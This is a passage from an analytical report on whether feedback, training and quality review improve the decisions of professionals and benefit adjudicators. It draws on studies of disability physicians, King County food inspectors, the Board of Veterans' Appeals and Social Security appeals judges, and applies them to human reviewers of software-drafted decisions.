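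The researchers then examined the files of 114 workers, 56 of whom had a trained physician. They scored 12 points in five groups, and trained physicians did better in four of the five:

| Share of files that at least minimally followed the guideline | Trained | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring the recovery process | 43% | 21% |
| Identifying the problem | 54% | 31% |
| Treatment | 54% | 31% |
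| Preventing a relapse | 29% | 12% |
| Prompt and regular contact | 41% | 52% |

These levels are modest after a year of meetings. Across both groups, most files met the full standard on only one of the 12 points, a prompt first appointment. The trained physicians did better in every row except the last, which covers early appointments and regular contact with the worker and the employer, and the difference there is not statistically significant. Physicians had told the researchers in earlier interviews that employers often bought only a minimum of services, which limited how often they could see anyone, and a discussion group can't do much to change what employers buy.

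This project also tracked outcomes for 3,228 workers. Those whose physicians had been trained did not have shorter sickness absences. A further analysis found no link between better overall use of the guideline and an earlier return to work. However, workers returned to full duties earlier when the physician and employer were in regular contact, which the training had failed to improve. Joosen and colleagues note that hardly anyone followed the guideline well, so they could not tell from their data what good adherence would achieve.

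### Adherence, agreement and correctness

Training changed what these physicians wrote in their reports more reliably than it changed how closely they agreed. A course can teach physicians to record how severe a depression is, and anyone who reads the report can check whether they did. But two physicians who both record it properly can still disagree about how many hours the person can work. None of the studies measured whether claimants got the right decision.

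These studies also provide little evidence about which steps are worth enforcing. Only one of the dozen measurable steps in the occupational physicians' guideline was linked to an earlier return to work. In the Swiss interviews, agreement was closer when claimants were asked about their work, though the questions may not have been the cause. An agency that rewards staff for completing every step on a list could spend most of its training budget on steps that make no difference.

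Researchers could use the acted cases they already have to partly test whether physicians' decisions are correct. For example, the claimant in one script could mention a medicine that makes him drowsy every afternoon, and a panel of physicians could agree beforehand that this rules out driving a delivery van. A trained physician who still declared him fit for that job would clearly be wrong. A second script without the medicine would show whether physicians had just become more likely to declare people unfit. Such a trial would show whether a course helps physicians notice facts that should change their decision. It would provide little evidence about judgments such as whether someone with depression can work 20 or 30 hours a week, on which even the panel might disagree.

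## What makes feedback change professional work

The disability physicians got comments from a trainer only during the course. An agency can also give people ongoing feedback on their ordinary work. Most of the evidence on ongoing feedback comes from doctors treating patients, and the best trial in government studied restaurant inspectors. Neither group reviewed automated decisions.

### One wrong refusal, reported in different ways

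Suppose a warehouse worker quits because her doctor has told her to stop lifting. The doctor's letter is in her file, but the software fails to read it and drafts a decision refusing her unemployment benefits because she quit without good cause. The reviewer signs the decision, and five months later the worker wins her appeal.

The reviewer would learn from outcome feedback that she signed a wrong refusal. With process feedback, she would learn that the letter was on page 14, that the draft didn't mention it, and that leaving work on medical advice counts as good cause. If she hears only the outcome, she has to guess what went wrong, and she might decide that the appeals referee is lenient or start doubting every refusal of someone who quit. The outcome also doesn't always show whether she reviewed the case well. If the worker had first produced the letter at the appeal, the reviewer would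 have been right to sign on the evidence she had.

The agency could send its comments to the reviewer alone, or tell the whole team that reviewers missed medical letters in nine refusals last quarter. Telling the team alerts colleagues who might make the same mistake, but the reviewer may not realise that one of the nine was hers.

The effect of feedback also depends on whether the agency uses the finding to train the reviewer or to assess her performance. If the finding counts towards her annual appraisal, she has a reason to argue that the letter was ambiguous, and to protect herself by flagging every claim that contains a medical document. Her detection rate might then rise without her getting any better at telling wrong decisions from correct ones.

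### Audit and feedback in health care

In health care, "audit and feedback" means measuring professionals' work against a standard and telling them the result. The largest collection of evidence is *Audit and feedback*, a review from Cochrane, which compiles medical research. The update by Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues (2025) covers 292 randomised trials. Physicians received the feedback in 81% of them, and the trials most often concerned prescribing or test ordering.

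The median improvement over groups without feedback was 2.7 percentage points. The middle half of the results ran from 0 to 8.6 points, so in about a quarter of them feedback made no difference or made things worse. An analysis that gave more weight to larger samples put the average gain at 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If doctors had been giving the recommended treatment to 60 patients in every 100, feedback would raise that to about 63 on the first figure and 66 on the second. Some of the gain may come from other help, because clinicians also received education in more than half of the trial groups. (The 2012 edition, with 140 trials, had put the median at 4.3 points, according to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*.)

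The gains were larger where performance had been poor to begin with. They were also larger when the feedback:

- concerned the individual's own work rather than the team's;
- compared it with the best performers or a benchmark;
- involved a respected colleague whom the recipient already knew;
- allowed discussion instead of arriving only in writing;
- came with a specific plan for improvement and help in acting on it.

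Comparison with the average of all colleagues had no significant effect. For the warehouse claim, a plan might be as simple as "open every medical document that the draft doesn't cite".

Most of these findings are fragile because they come from comparing different trials, and other differences between the trials could explain them. For example, the 2012 edition linked repeated feedback to larger effects, but the update links it to smaller ones, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps people repeat feedback when a habit is hard to change. The advantage of individual feedback is also uncertain. Ho and Sherman (2017), in *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, review ways to improve officials' decisions and cite an earlier meta-analysis of health care trials in which group and individual feedback worked about equally well.

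A bigger difficulty in applying these findings to reviewers is that the trials measured adherence to recommended practice. A reviewer who opens the medical file six percentage points more often won't necessarily catch more errors.

### When feedback makes people worse

Feedback can worsen performance, in medicine and elsewhere. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effects from many kinds of task. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person who received feedback would do better than about 66% of those who didn't. But feedback made performance worse in more than a third of the cases, and chance variation between samples could not explain this.

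Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that telling people about their failures worked better or worse, on average, than telling them about their successes. So an agency can't count on making feedback more effective by having supervisors mention only what reviewers did well.

Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is that feedback changes what people pay attention to. It can direct attention to the details of the task, to how hard they are trying, or to themselves, and it works less well as attention moves closer to the self. For example, "You missed the letter on page 14" keeps a reviewer's attention on the file, while "You are among the five least accurate reviewers in this office" makes her think about her reputation or her job. Kluger and DeNisi called their theory preliminary. They tested it by comparing existing studies, so it has the same weakness as Cochrane's list of helpful features.

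Research on rankings fits the theory fairly well. Ho and Sherman describe a trial in which trainee health workers did worse in exams when they learned their rank, and another in which sales improved after staff stopped receiving such comparisons. Some studies of private firms found benefits, but Ho and Sherman conclude that telling people their rank doesn't appear to work well.

This seems to conflict with Cochrane's support for comparisons with top performers. The explanation may be that people learn different things from the two comparisons. A doctor who learns that her best colleagues give the recommended treatment to 90% of patients knows that 90% is achievable. If she learns only that she ranks 30th out of 40, she knows that she is behind but not what she should change.

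Feedback that counts towards pay or promotion can also lead people to improve the measure instead of the work. Ho and Sherman cite research on American job-training centres that were judged partly on how many participants had jobs in the thirteenth week after finishing. Staff manipulated participants' official finish dates to improve the figures. A reviewer whose appraisal counted confirmed errors could do something similar by looking for wrong digits, which are easy to prove, and approving doubtful rulings on good cause.

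### What a reviewer learns from an approved denial

Reviewers can draw lessons from their work without being sent feedback. Whether those lessons are right depends on conditions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) set out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, who judged well under pressure. They expected to disagree but found that they agreed on most points.

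In their view, people develop skilled intuition only where regular cues point to the right answer and they have an adequate chance to learn those cues. Learning them requires long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Experienced nurses in neonatal units could recognise infections before the blood tests came back positive, because sick infants show early signs and soon become visibly ill. Stock pickers have no comparably reliable signs to learn. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise treat immediate, accurate feedback and a predictable task as requirements for expertise.

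Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review in which James Shanteau sorted occupations by how well experienced people performed. Accountants and insurance analysts did well, while court judges, psychiatrists and clinical psychologists did poorly. This isn't encouraging for disability benefits, where judges and psychiatrists make many of the assessments.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from regular feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments "kind" when feedback is accurate and "wicked" when it misleads. His best-known example of a wicked environment is an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He felt these patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them, and their illness seemed to confirm his intuition.

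A disability office could create a milder version of this. Suppose a reviewer approves a decision that wrongly refuses a benefit to a man who can't safely work. Without the benefit he has no income, so he takes a part-time job and endures the pain. If the reviewer hears about the job, she will probably conclude that she was right.

More often she will hear nothing. The untrained reviewer in the earlier example handled 1,000 decisions, missed 50 of the 100 wrong ones and flagged 90 correct ones. Suppose a colleague checks every flag and tells her the result. Suppose also that the 50 errors she missed are all refusals, and that only ten of those claimants appeal and win.

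| Reviewer's mistakes | Actual number | Number she hears about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions signed | 50 | 10 |

From the feedback she gets, the reviewer seems to raise nine false alarms for every error she misses, but the true ratio is less than two to one. If she tries to learn from this feedback, she will flag fewer decisions and miss more errors. She will also be too confident in the decisions she signs. She signed 860 and learned of ten mistakes, so she seems to be right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 94%.

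The ten successful appeals may not help her much either. They arrive months later, when she has probably forgotten the file, and she can't tell from a bare reversal what she overlooked. The Sydney passport officers were in a similar position, since they rarely found out when they had accepted the wrong face.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, which matters even though a reviewer can catch errors by looking up the rule and reading the evidence. She can't check every sentence of every draft with equal care in 20 minutes, so she relies on intuition to decide which drafts look odd enough to need a closer look. If her intuition is badly trained, she may never look up the rule that would have exposed the error.

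A reviewer may also be skilled at one part of the job and not at another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and say it is normal among professionals. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A reviewer who compares a wage in the draft with the payslip learns at once whether they match, but she gets no such answer when she judges whether a worker had good cause to quit. She could easily become good at the first task and assume she is equally good at the second. Kahneman and Klein warn that people's confidence is a poor guide to which of their intuitions are correct.

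The agency can supply some of the missing answers by having someone decide a random sample of her signed cases again. In the example, rechecking 100 of the 860 would turn up about six errors. That is too few to measher detection rate, but the agency could explain to her what she missed in each case, including those where the claimant never appealed. Memoranda to veterans' judges and the Social Security Administration's feedback tools are meant to give adjudicators some of this information.

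Reviewers can also learn from other people's experience. Kahneman and Klein describe how researchers questioned the neonatal nurses about particular cases, worked out which signs they had noticed, and turned these into a course for new nurses. Some of the signs were not yet in the medical literature. An agency could question its best reviewers in the same way, provided it had identified them by measuring their performance rather than by picking the most experienced or most confident.

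### Food inspectors who worked in pairs

Rigorous evidence about feedback in government is scarce. Ho and Sherman looked for studies of seven ways to manage the quality of officials' decisions, including training, peer review, monitoring, audits and appeals. They found almost no systematic evidence on training before people start a job. They cautiously conclude that peer review and monitoring during the work succeed more often than audits and appeals afterwards. But the effects of several monitoring schemes faded, sometimes because managers stopped enforcing them.

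The only randomised trial of peer review in a government agency that they found was one of Ho's own. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes how the health department for Seattle and King County randomly assigned half of its food safety inspectors to review each other's work. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading the inspection, separately recorded health code violations, and then discussed their differences. At weekly meetings, the group went over the rules that had caused the most confusion.

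Inspectors looking at identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. One of them told Ho that they had thought they knew the code, and that comparing assessments was a "wake-up call". Inspectors usually worked alone, so they would not have learned on the job that a colleague would have scored the same kitchen differently.

Ho then compared over 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups had carried out on their own. Peer review raised the number of violations detected and scored by 17% to 19%. Results also varied less between inspectors, because most of the increase came from people who had rarely cited anyone before. For example, if two inspectors cite two and six violations in similar restaurants, and the first starts citing 3.4 while the second still cites six, the average rises from 4 to 4.7, about 18%, and the gap between them falls from 4 to 2.6.

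This is good evidence that feedback from colleagues can change what officials do when they are alone, but weaker evidence that they became more accurate. Ho and Sherman say the trial increased accuracy as well as consistency, but there could also be more citations and smaller differences if lenient inspectors had just become stricter. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know how many of the extra violations were real.

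Some inspectors did learn to find things they would otherwise have missed. Three mentioned a colleague with 18 years' experience who asked delicatessen managers to take their meat slicers apart. A slicer can look spotless and still be contaminated inside, so copying him should improve sensitivity. The pairs also gave each other process feedback on the same day, with the evidence in front of them and without a supervisor's appraisal. The trial tested the visits and meetings as a package, so we can't tell which part had the most effect. Ho reports that reviewing each other didn't cause the tension staff had feared, and the department has kept the practice.

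The King County trial counted the violations that inspectors cited, the health care trials measured compliance with recommended practice, and Kluger and DeNisi combined results from very different tasks. None of these studies reports detection or false alarm rates for reviewers of automated decisions, or shows whether feedback makes those reviewers less likely to accept a wrong draft.

Peer review might work less well for people who review automated decisions, because the inspectors judged kitchens without seeing a proposed answer. Suppose two reviewers each catch 50 of the same 100 wrong drafts. If their misses are unrelated, they will disagree about 50 drafts, learn something from each, and both miss only 25. But if both accept the software's argument in the same 50 cases, they will never disagree about a wrong draft, and they will both miss all 50 errors. An agency could reduce this risk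 by having one reviewer decide the claim from the file before seeing the draft. That would take longer, but the pair would be more likely to discover that the software had misled one of them.

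## Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Ho's trial with food inspectors showed that feedback changed what officials did, but it did not show whether they were right more often. Research on the Board of Veterans' Appeals comes closer to answering that, because veterans who lose there can appeal to a court. For more than a decade, the Board also selected decisions for quality review at random, so researchers could test whether reviewed decisions fared better in court than the rest.

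The Board's judges are adjudicators, but they resemble reviewers in that they sign decisions that staff attorneys draft.

### One draft in twenty

The Board started the programme in 1998. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) reports that the programme selected 5% to 10% of draft decisions at random, and full-time staff attorneys read them for legal errors. If the attorneys found an error, they wrote the judge a memorandum, and the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued the decision. The programme's stated aims were to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims sent back.

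In principle, this was better feedback than most of the professionals in the earlier studies received. It concerned the judge's own work, identified the error, and arrived in time to correct it.

The normal way to evaluate such a programme is to compare reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones, but this misleads if supervisors choose the cases. They may pick difficult ones, which are more likely to fail in court whatever the review achieves. Random selection avoids this problem because the two groups then contain, on average, the same mix of claims, judges and lawyers. Any consistent difference in their later outcomes must therefore come from the review.

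Ho and three colleagues compared reviewed and unreviewed decisions using the Board's internal records on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. One of them, David Ames, had been the Board's chief of quality review and had come to suspect that the reviews weren't helping veterans. The researchers found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed decisions or how often the court sent them back.

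### How large an effect the study could have missed

Ho and colleagues describe their estimates as precise. As a rough illustration of that precision, suppose the attorneys review 1,000 drafts and write memoranda on 60, which would match the 94% accuracy rate the Board reported for 2018. Only some of those drafts would have led to a remand.

Figures from 2023 give an idea of how many. The Board's vice chairman, Kenneth Arnold, testified that veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions, according to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Examining the VA Appeals Process* (2024). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the court sends back over 80% of the appealed cases, wholly or in part (GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) has the details). At those rates, about 80 of the 1,000 decisions would go to court and 64 would come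 back. If judges fully corrected every error they heard about, the effect would depend on which drafts the attorneys had flagged:

| Drafts that get a memorandum | Remands per 1,000 decisions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 64 |
| 60 drafts no more likely than others to come back | 60 |
| 60 drafts that would all have come back | 4 |

If the Board selected 5% of the 600,000 cases, the study compared about 30,000 reviewed decisions with 570,000 others. With groups that large, the remand rates would seldom differ by more than three per 1,000 by chance alone. A fall from 64 remands per 1,000 to 4 would almost certainly have shown up in the results, though a fall from 64 to 60 might not have. The result therefore suggests that the attorneys mostly failed to flag the drafts that the court would have remanded, or that judges didn't correct the flagged drafts well enough to satisfy the court.

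### Correcting a draft and teaching a judge

*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, the companion article in the *Stanford Law Review* by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, reports that selected cases "fared no better" than the others. That comparison tests whether the review corrected the selected drafts. It can't show whether judges learned from the memoranda, because a judge who learned something would apply it to all her later cases, selected or not, and both groups would improve.

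Researchers could use the same random selection to test whether judges learn from the reviews. By chance, some judges will have had more drafts selected than others in a given year, so researchers could compare how the two groups' later decisions fared in court. They could also compare a judge's decisions on one point of law before and after a memorandum about it.

Judges would probably learn little from the review anyway, because each would receive so few memoranda. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a 2019 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, where Ho is a senior fellow, reports that about 90 judges decided about 50,000 cases a year, or roughly 550 each. If 5% were selected, the attorneys would read about 28 of a judge's drafts a year, and at a 94% accuracy rate the judge would get fewer than two memoranda. Even if 10% were selected, she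 would get about three, possibly on unrelated points of law. This is much less frequent than the feedback in King County, where inspectors spent a day every week with a colleague.

She also heard nothing about the drafts that passed. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report to a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends telling adjudicators about those drafts too. Otherwise a judge can't tell whether the attorneys approved a draft or never checked it.

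### How 94% accuracy can go with frequent remands

For over a decade the Board told Congress and the public that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. Critics contrasted this with the court's record of sending back most of the cases it received. Both figures can be true, because the accuracy rate covers all decisions and the remand rate covers only those that veterans appealed. In the example above, 64 of 1,000 decisions came back from court. If the other 936 were all sound, the Board would be 94% accurate, even though the court had sent back four-fifths of the cases it received.

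Better evidence comes from decisions that both the quality attorneys and the court examined. When the attorneys had found no error and the veteran appealed, the court still sent the case back nearly three-quarters of the time. In a SIEPR op-ed, *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, Ho and David Marcus add that the attorneys found defective reasoning at one-sixth the rate the court did in the same decisions. If the court's view is taken as correct, the attorneys detected at most about 17% of the decisions with defective reasoning. Judges can't learn from the attorneys' memoranda about errors the attorneys missed or chose not to count.

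The attorneys may well have noticed more errors than they counted. Ho, Marcus and Ray cite the Board's 2002 annual report, where the standard was that an error counted if it would be "outcome determinative" on appeal, so the attorneys were supposed to predict whether the court would overturn the decision. SIEPR reports that, in practice, the Board counted errors extremely deferentially. Ho, Marcus and Ray warn that pressure to report high accuracy can make such a standard more lenient without anyone formally changing it.

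That pressure existed because the programme's two aims conflicted. Every error the attorneys wrote up gave a judge the chance to correct a decision, but it also lowered the accuracy rate that the Board presented to Congress. The Board's performance measures affected its funding, so it had a reason to find few errors. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme's failure was "likely by design". The companion article goes further and says that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

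The evidence that the review was lenient seems strong, but the evidence about motive is harder to assess. Ames knew the programme from the inside, so he is well informed but not neutral. There can also be good reasons for a lenient standard. Ho, Marcus and Ray concede that under a very strict standard, the quality team could substitute its judgment for the adjudicator's on questions where reasonable people differ. The office would have had an incentive to undercount errors even if everyone in it had meant well.

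### Whether the court is a fair yardstick

The court sent back three-quarters of the cleared decisions that veterans appealed. Veterans and their lawyers choose which decisions to appeal, and presumably prefer cases they can win, so the figure doesn't show that three-quarters of all cleared decisions were flawed. The way they choose doesn't undermine the finding that review had no effect on remands, because they chose in the same way for reviewed and unreviewed decisions.

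Ho, Marcus and Ray answer that decisions nobody appeals can also contain many errors. They cite the 2019 study, which found that errors were about as common in non-appealed cases as in all cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because more than nine-tenths of all cases are not appealed. Suppose 10% of appealed decisions contained errors and 5.7% of the others did. The rate for all cases would be about 6%, which is hard to distinguish from 5.7%, even though errors would be nearly twice as common in appealed cases. The finding does count against the idea that almost all flawed decisions end up in court.

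The Board disputes that a remand shows the original decision was bad. Arnold argued this in his opening statement to the House committee, answering critics in general without mentioning the 2019 study. He said that 78% of appeals return to the Board without a judge of the court having seen them. The veteran's lawyer and lawyers for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) agree to return the case, usually so that the Board can better explain a refusal. Arnold compared these remands to legal settlements. He said that they generate $45 to $50 million a year in attorneys' fees and that relatively few veterans get more money afterwards. When the court's judges rule on the merits, he said, they affirm about 500 decisions a year and reverse one or two dozen.

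GAO's analysis found that about three-quarters of the recorded reasons for remand concerned inadequate explanations. Many of the decisions remanded for that reason may still have had the right result, so the share of veterans who wrongly lost benefits may be much lower than the remand rate suggests.

The comparison of affirmances with reversals is less persuasive, because it leaves out the cases that judges send back. The Board's written comments to GAO also weaken it by explaining that reversals are rare because the court reverses only "clearly erroneous" findings. A low number of reversals is therefore weak evidence of how many ordinary mistakes there are. The 500 affirmances are only about 6% or 7% of the 7,000 to 9,000 appeals a year. Just before Arnold spoke, the subcommittee's chairman had said that, by the court's account, only 5% of the Board's appealed denials in fiscal year 2022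 were legally correct. The chairman and Arnold were probably describing much the same cases.

Court officials told GAO that when the parties agree to return a case, VA generally acknowledges a factual or legal error or a need for more information. VA's Office of General Counsel negotiates these agreements, and in 2010 the general counsel questioned the Board's accuracy figures because the remand rate was high.

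If the Board is right that most remands concern explanations, the programme could have improved some outcomes without reducing remands. A memorandum might have corrected the date from which a veteran was owed money, for example, while the court still objected to the reasoning on another part of the claim. But a memorandum that turned a wrongful refusal into an award would often have removed the reason to appeal, and appeals didn't fall either. (Corrections in the other direction would have added appeals, since a veteran who loses an unjustified award has a new reason to go to court.)

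### What the null result covers

The study tested a review in which the Board checked a small random sample of decisions, attorneys applied a forgiving standard, and judges received a memorandum only about errors that met that standard. The review did not achieve the programme's aim of reducing appeals or remands. The programme may have given judges very little good feedback, so the result doesn't show that they ignore it. It also doesn't show what a stricter review would have achieved.

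Ho, Marcus and Ray recommend sending feedback to the support staff who help prepare decisions as well as to the adjudicator. They also suggest basing training on errors that recur across many decisions, so that what the attorneys find in one file can improve decisions they haven't reviewed. Ames designed a different pilot while he ran the quality office, and the companion article bases its proposals on it. The broad idea is reasonable but needs its own test, ideally one that again uses random selection.

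The 2019 study also shows how little an office can learn from its own accuracy figure. The Board's rate stayed above 90%, which made the programme look successful, but review made no measurable difference in court.

### GAO's audit and the Board's response

The Board still runs a version of the programme. GAO examined it in 2023 and found more safeguards against unfair criticism of judges than its earlier history might suggest. Attorneys work through checklists and look for errors that the Board calls "undebatable". When an attorney finds a possible error, a majority of the team and its chief must agree before the judge hears about it. The judge can then correct the draft, ask for reconsideration or leave it unchanged. The office also circulates a monthly digest of errors and runs training on common ones.

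This standard protects the judges' independence, but it will let through many decisions that the court later sends back for a better explanation, because attorneys look only for undebatable errors and the adequacy of an explanation is usually debatable. Board officials told GAO that reducing court remands wasn't their goal, although it had been one of the original programme's two stated aims.

In fiscal year 2022 the attorneys found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they checked under the appeal rules that took effect in 2019, an accuracy rate of 91.9% against the Board's target of 92%. At the same error rate, about 1,900 of the 23,529 decisions the Board issued under those rules that year would have been flawed. Even if judges corrected all 144 drafts, more than 1,700 flawed decisions would still have gone out to veterans. Checking a sample can therefore prevent many errors only if the findings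 also change how cases outside the sample are decided.

The Board didn't monitor whether judges corrected the errors noted in the memoranda, and officials were unsure that monitoring would be useful. They hadn't fully analysed the causes of the most common errors or of the court's remands. The most common error, 31% of all errors from 2020 to 2022, was sending a case back to the department's claims office when the law didn't allow it. Officials suspected that some judges were applying the old rules because they thought it would help the veteran, but they hadn't formally studied this.

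They missed an even better opportunity with jurisdiction errors, in which the Board decides an issue it has no power to decide. These fell from about 20% of errors in 2020 and 2021 to 4% in 2022, and officials didn't know why. If a memorandum, a digest or a training session had caused the drop, the Board would have had an example of feedback that worked. A change in the cases or in how attorneys classified errors could also have caused it.

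A single official calculated the Board's accuracy rate, and nobody checked the result. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined, so GAO couldn't verify the rates for those years. In group discussions, most judges and attorneys said the memoranda, digests and training were generally helpful. But some preferred an unofficial blog on case law that colleagues had started, and a few praised the daily emails in which one judge summarised the court's decisions.

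The Board has since fixed part of this. In December 2024 it adopted a written procedure under which a second official certifies the calculation, and it now calls the result a "quality assurance rate". Judges who receive a memorandum have ten days to say whether they will correct the error. The Board reports the share who say yes as a compliance rate, which officials described as high in 2025. GAO considers its recommendations on calculating the rate and monitoring judges' responses implemented. But the compliance rate relies on what judges report, and self-reports can be inaccurate. Most of the Swiss psychiatrists said they had used an interview method that barely appeared in their transcripts. Checking the issued decisions would be more convincing, and with roughly 150 flawed drafts a year, it wouldn't take long.

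Two other recommendations remained open at GAO's last updates in March 2025. In one, GAO asks the Board to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently. GAO had made a similar request of the whole department in 2002, according to its *VA Disability Benefits* (2005). The Board rejects the current recommendation, arguing that judges must be independent and that different facts justify different results. GAO replies that the study would look for shared misunderstandings of the law and wouldn't force any judge to decide differently.

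GAO's other recommendation is that the Board find out what causes common errors and remands, and whether its training and feedback reduce them. The Board has hired a consultant to help. It also says that it now sends judges a monthly report on their decisions that the court has sent back, and returns each case to the judge who signed the decision. Judges therefore get feedback from the court instead of from colleagues who apply a more lenient standard, though it comes much later than a memorandum on a draft. Under a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, the employees who draft the decisions would also receive the court's order and some incentive to read it. GAO is still waiting for the Board's written plan and for examples of how it assesses the results.

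## Feedback at the Social Security Administration

The roughly 1,500 administrative law judges who hear disability appeals at the Social Security Administration (SSA) learn of their mistakes when the agency's Appeals Council sends cases back to them. The Council sent back an estimated 30,000 cases in fiscal year 2013, or roughly 20 per judge, based on figures in Ray and Lubbers (2015), *A Government Success Story*. That is far more frequent feedback than at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where quality review would have sent each judge fewer than two memoranda a year. The SSA judges decided cases themselves and had no software recommendation to check.

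For a long time, judges don't seem to have learned much from the remands. Ray and Lubbers write that the most common reasons for sending cases back stayed about the same over the years, and that reports on small random samples of decisions didn't change much either. They relied mainly on the impressions of people who worked at the Council, because its computers tracked where a case was but not what was wrong with the decision.

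Gerald Ray, one of those people, was deputy executive director of the Council's office and helped build the system that followed. Jeffrey Lubbers advised the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends better procedures to agencies. According to the article's subtitle, the Conference gave the work a push. Both men know the programme well, but they also had reasons to want it to succeed.

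### From a remand to a training module

A judge works through up to five questions: whether the claimant is working, whether the impairment is severe, whether it matches an official list of disabling conditions, whether the claimant can still do their old work and, if not, whether they can do other work. Council members turned the rules behind these questions into a decision tree with about 2,000 possible outcomes. Since March 2008, staff who check a judge's decision have answered on-screen questions about whether the judge followed the right path through the tree. There are more than 500 of these on-screen questions, but each case needs only some of them. Ho, Marcus and Ray add that the Council identified 156 types of error and gave each a numeric code.

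One common error concerns the judge's finding on what the claimant can still do, which the agency calls residual functional capacity. Suppose a judge refuses a nurse's claim on the grounds that she can stand for six hours a day, but doesn't mention her doctor's opinion that she can stand for only two. The nurse asks the Council to review the decision. A staff attorney, prompted by on-screen questions, checks how the judge dealt with the medical opinions and records the code for an opinion the judge didn't mention. The Council then sends the case back with an order explaining the problem.

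The judge can also look up the reason in "How MI Doing?", a web tool from 2011 (MI stands for management information). The tool compares the judge's output and remands with those of colleagues and suggests a training module on the error. Modules range from a printable desk guide to a full explanation of the rules and the usual ways of misapplying them. This is process feedback, and it directs training to the people who make the mistake, so everyone else doesn't have to take it.

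Council staff also plot the codes on heat maps that show which judges and offices make which errors. The agency can then offer training to a judge who keeps overlooking medical opinions. If nearly all judges make the same mistake, the rule may be unclear, and the agency may do better to rewrite it.

The feedback has two large gaps. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) cites an Inspector General's finding that about half of the remanded cases in a sample went to a different judge. So the nurse's first judge might never see her file again, and would then learn of the error only by opening the tool. The agency also doesn't track how often judges use the tool.

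Remands also give judges little feedback on their awards. Only 2.6% of the requests for review in fiscal year 2016 concerned decisions wholly or partly in the claimant's favour. To fill this gap, the Council started checking a random sample of awards in fiscal year 2011, before the agency paid them.

Under a scheme that Ho, Marcus and Ray describe, a judge who thinks a remand was wrong can also challenge it, and the appeals judge who ordered it must respond. If they still disagree, a panel of two managers from each side decides. This seems sensible where the reference standard is itself in dispute, because the person giving the feedback is sometimes wrong.

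### Limits on reviewing judges

The law protects administrative law judges from pressure by the agency that employs them. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Review of Administrative Law Judges' Decisions* (2012), the agency may not give judges performance appraisals and can discipline them only if a separate federal board finds good cause. The agency believes it can't discipline judges just because it dislikes the outcome of particular cases.

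The agency also has to be careful about whose work it checks. In 1981 it began reviewing the decisions of judges who awarded benefits unusually often. The judges' association sued, and in 1984 a federal court said the programme had created an "atmosphere of tension and unfairness", though it didn't find that the agency had broken the law. Under rules from 1998, the agency can't select decisions for review before payment based on the judge or hearing office. It can study a particular judge's work later, but by then it usually can't change the decisions.

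In these later studies, which the agency calls focused reviews, a team of attorneys takes at least 60 of a judge's cases, examines some of them in depth and reports to senior managers. The managers can arrange training or order the judge to follow agency policy. If the team finds that the judge awarded a benefit wrongly, the claimant normally keeps it. This is a reasonable way to separate feedback from pressure over individual cases, but it means the agency can find a judge's mistakes and not correct them.

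Early on, the agency didn't tell most judges what it had found. In fiscal year 2011, its staff checked 3,692 awards. The Council took up 813 of them and sent 550 back, about one for every three judges. Judges heard about the cases that came back, but not about those that passed or those that the Council decided itself. The agency also did seven special studies of individual decision-makers, and only one judge knew about any of them. The agency ordered that judge to follow its policies, and the judge complied. The Inspector General concluded that the agency could deal with problems directly if it kept results for each judge and passed them on.

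### The results that Ray and Lubbers report

Ray and Lubbers support their claim of success mainly with these figures:

| Fiscal year | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appealable decisions that claimants took to the Council | 39.5% | 45.2% | 38.9% | 37.6% | 37.4% |
| Council's cases that it sent back to judges | 21.8% | 21.2% | 18.6% | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| Court remands as a share of new court cases | 49.5% | 43.7% | 40.4% | 37.2% | 47.4% |

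The share of cases the Council sent back fell by a third in four years, but this may not mean that decisions improved, because the Council itself decides what to send back. Its staff also became faster, handling about 146 requests per employee in 2013 compared with 100 in 2011. They may have had better tools and better decisions to read, or they may have spent less time looking for errors, and the share sent back would have fallen in either case.

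The courts provide an outside check. Their remands fell by 12 percentage points up to 2013 and then rose by 10 in a single year, so almost nothing was left of the improvement. Ray and Lubbers say that court remands declined and don't discuss the rise. (This rate is an imperfect measure, because it divides the year's remands by the year's new cases, and many of the remanded cases must have started earlier.)

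The training modules also came too late to have caused the improvement from 2010 to 2013. The Council launched them for hearing offices in August 2014, less than two months before the last year in the table ended. Judges may have benefited from earlier parts of the system, but as late as 2011 the agency wasn't telling most of them the results of its quality reviews.

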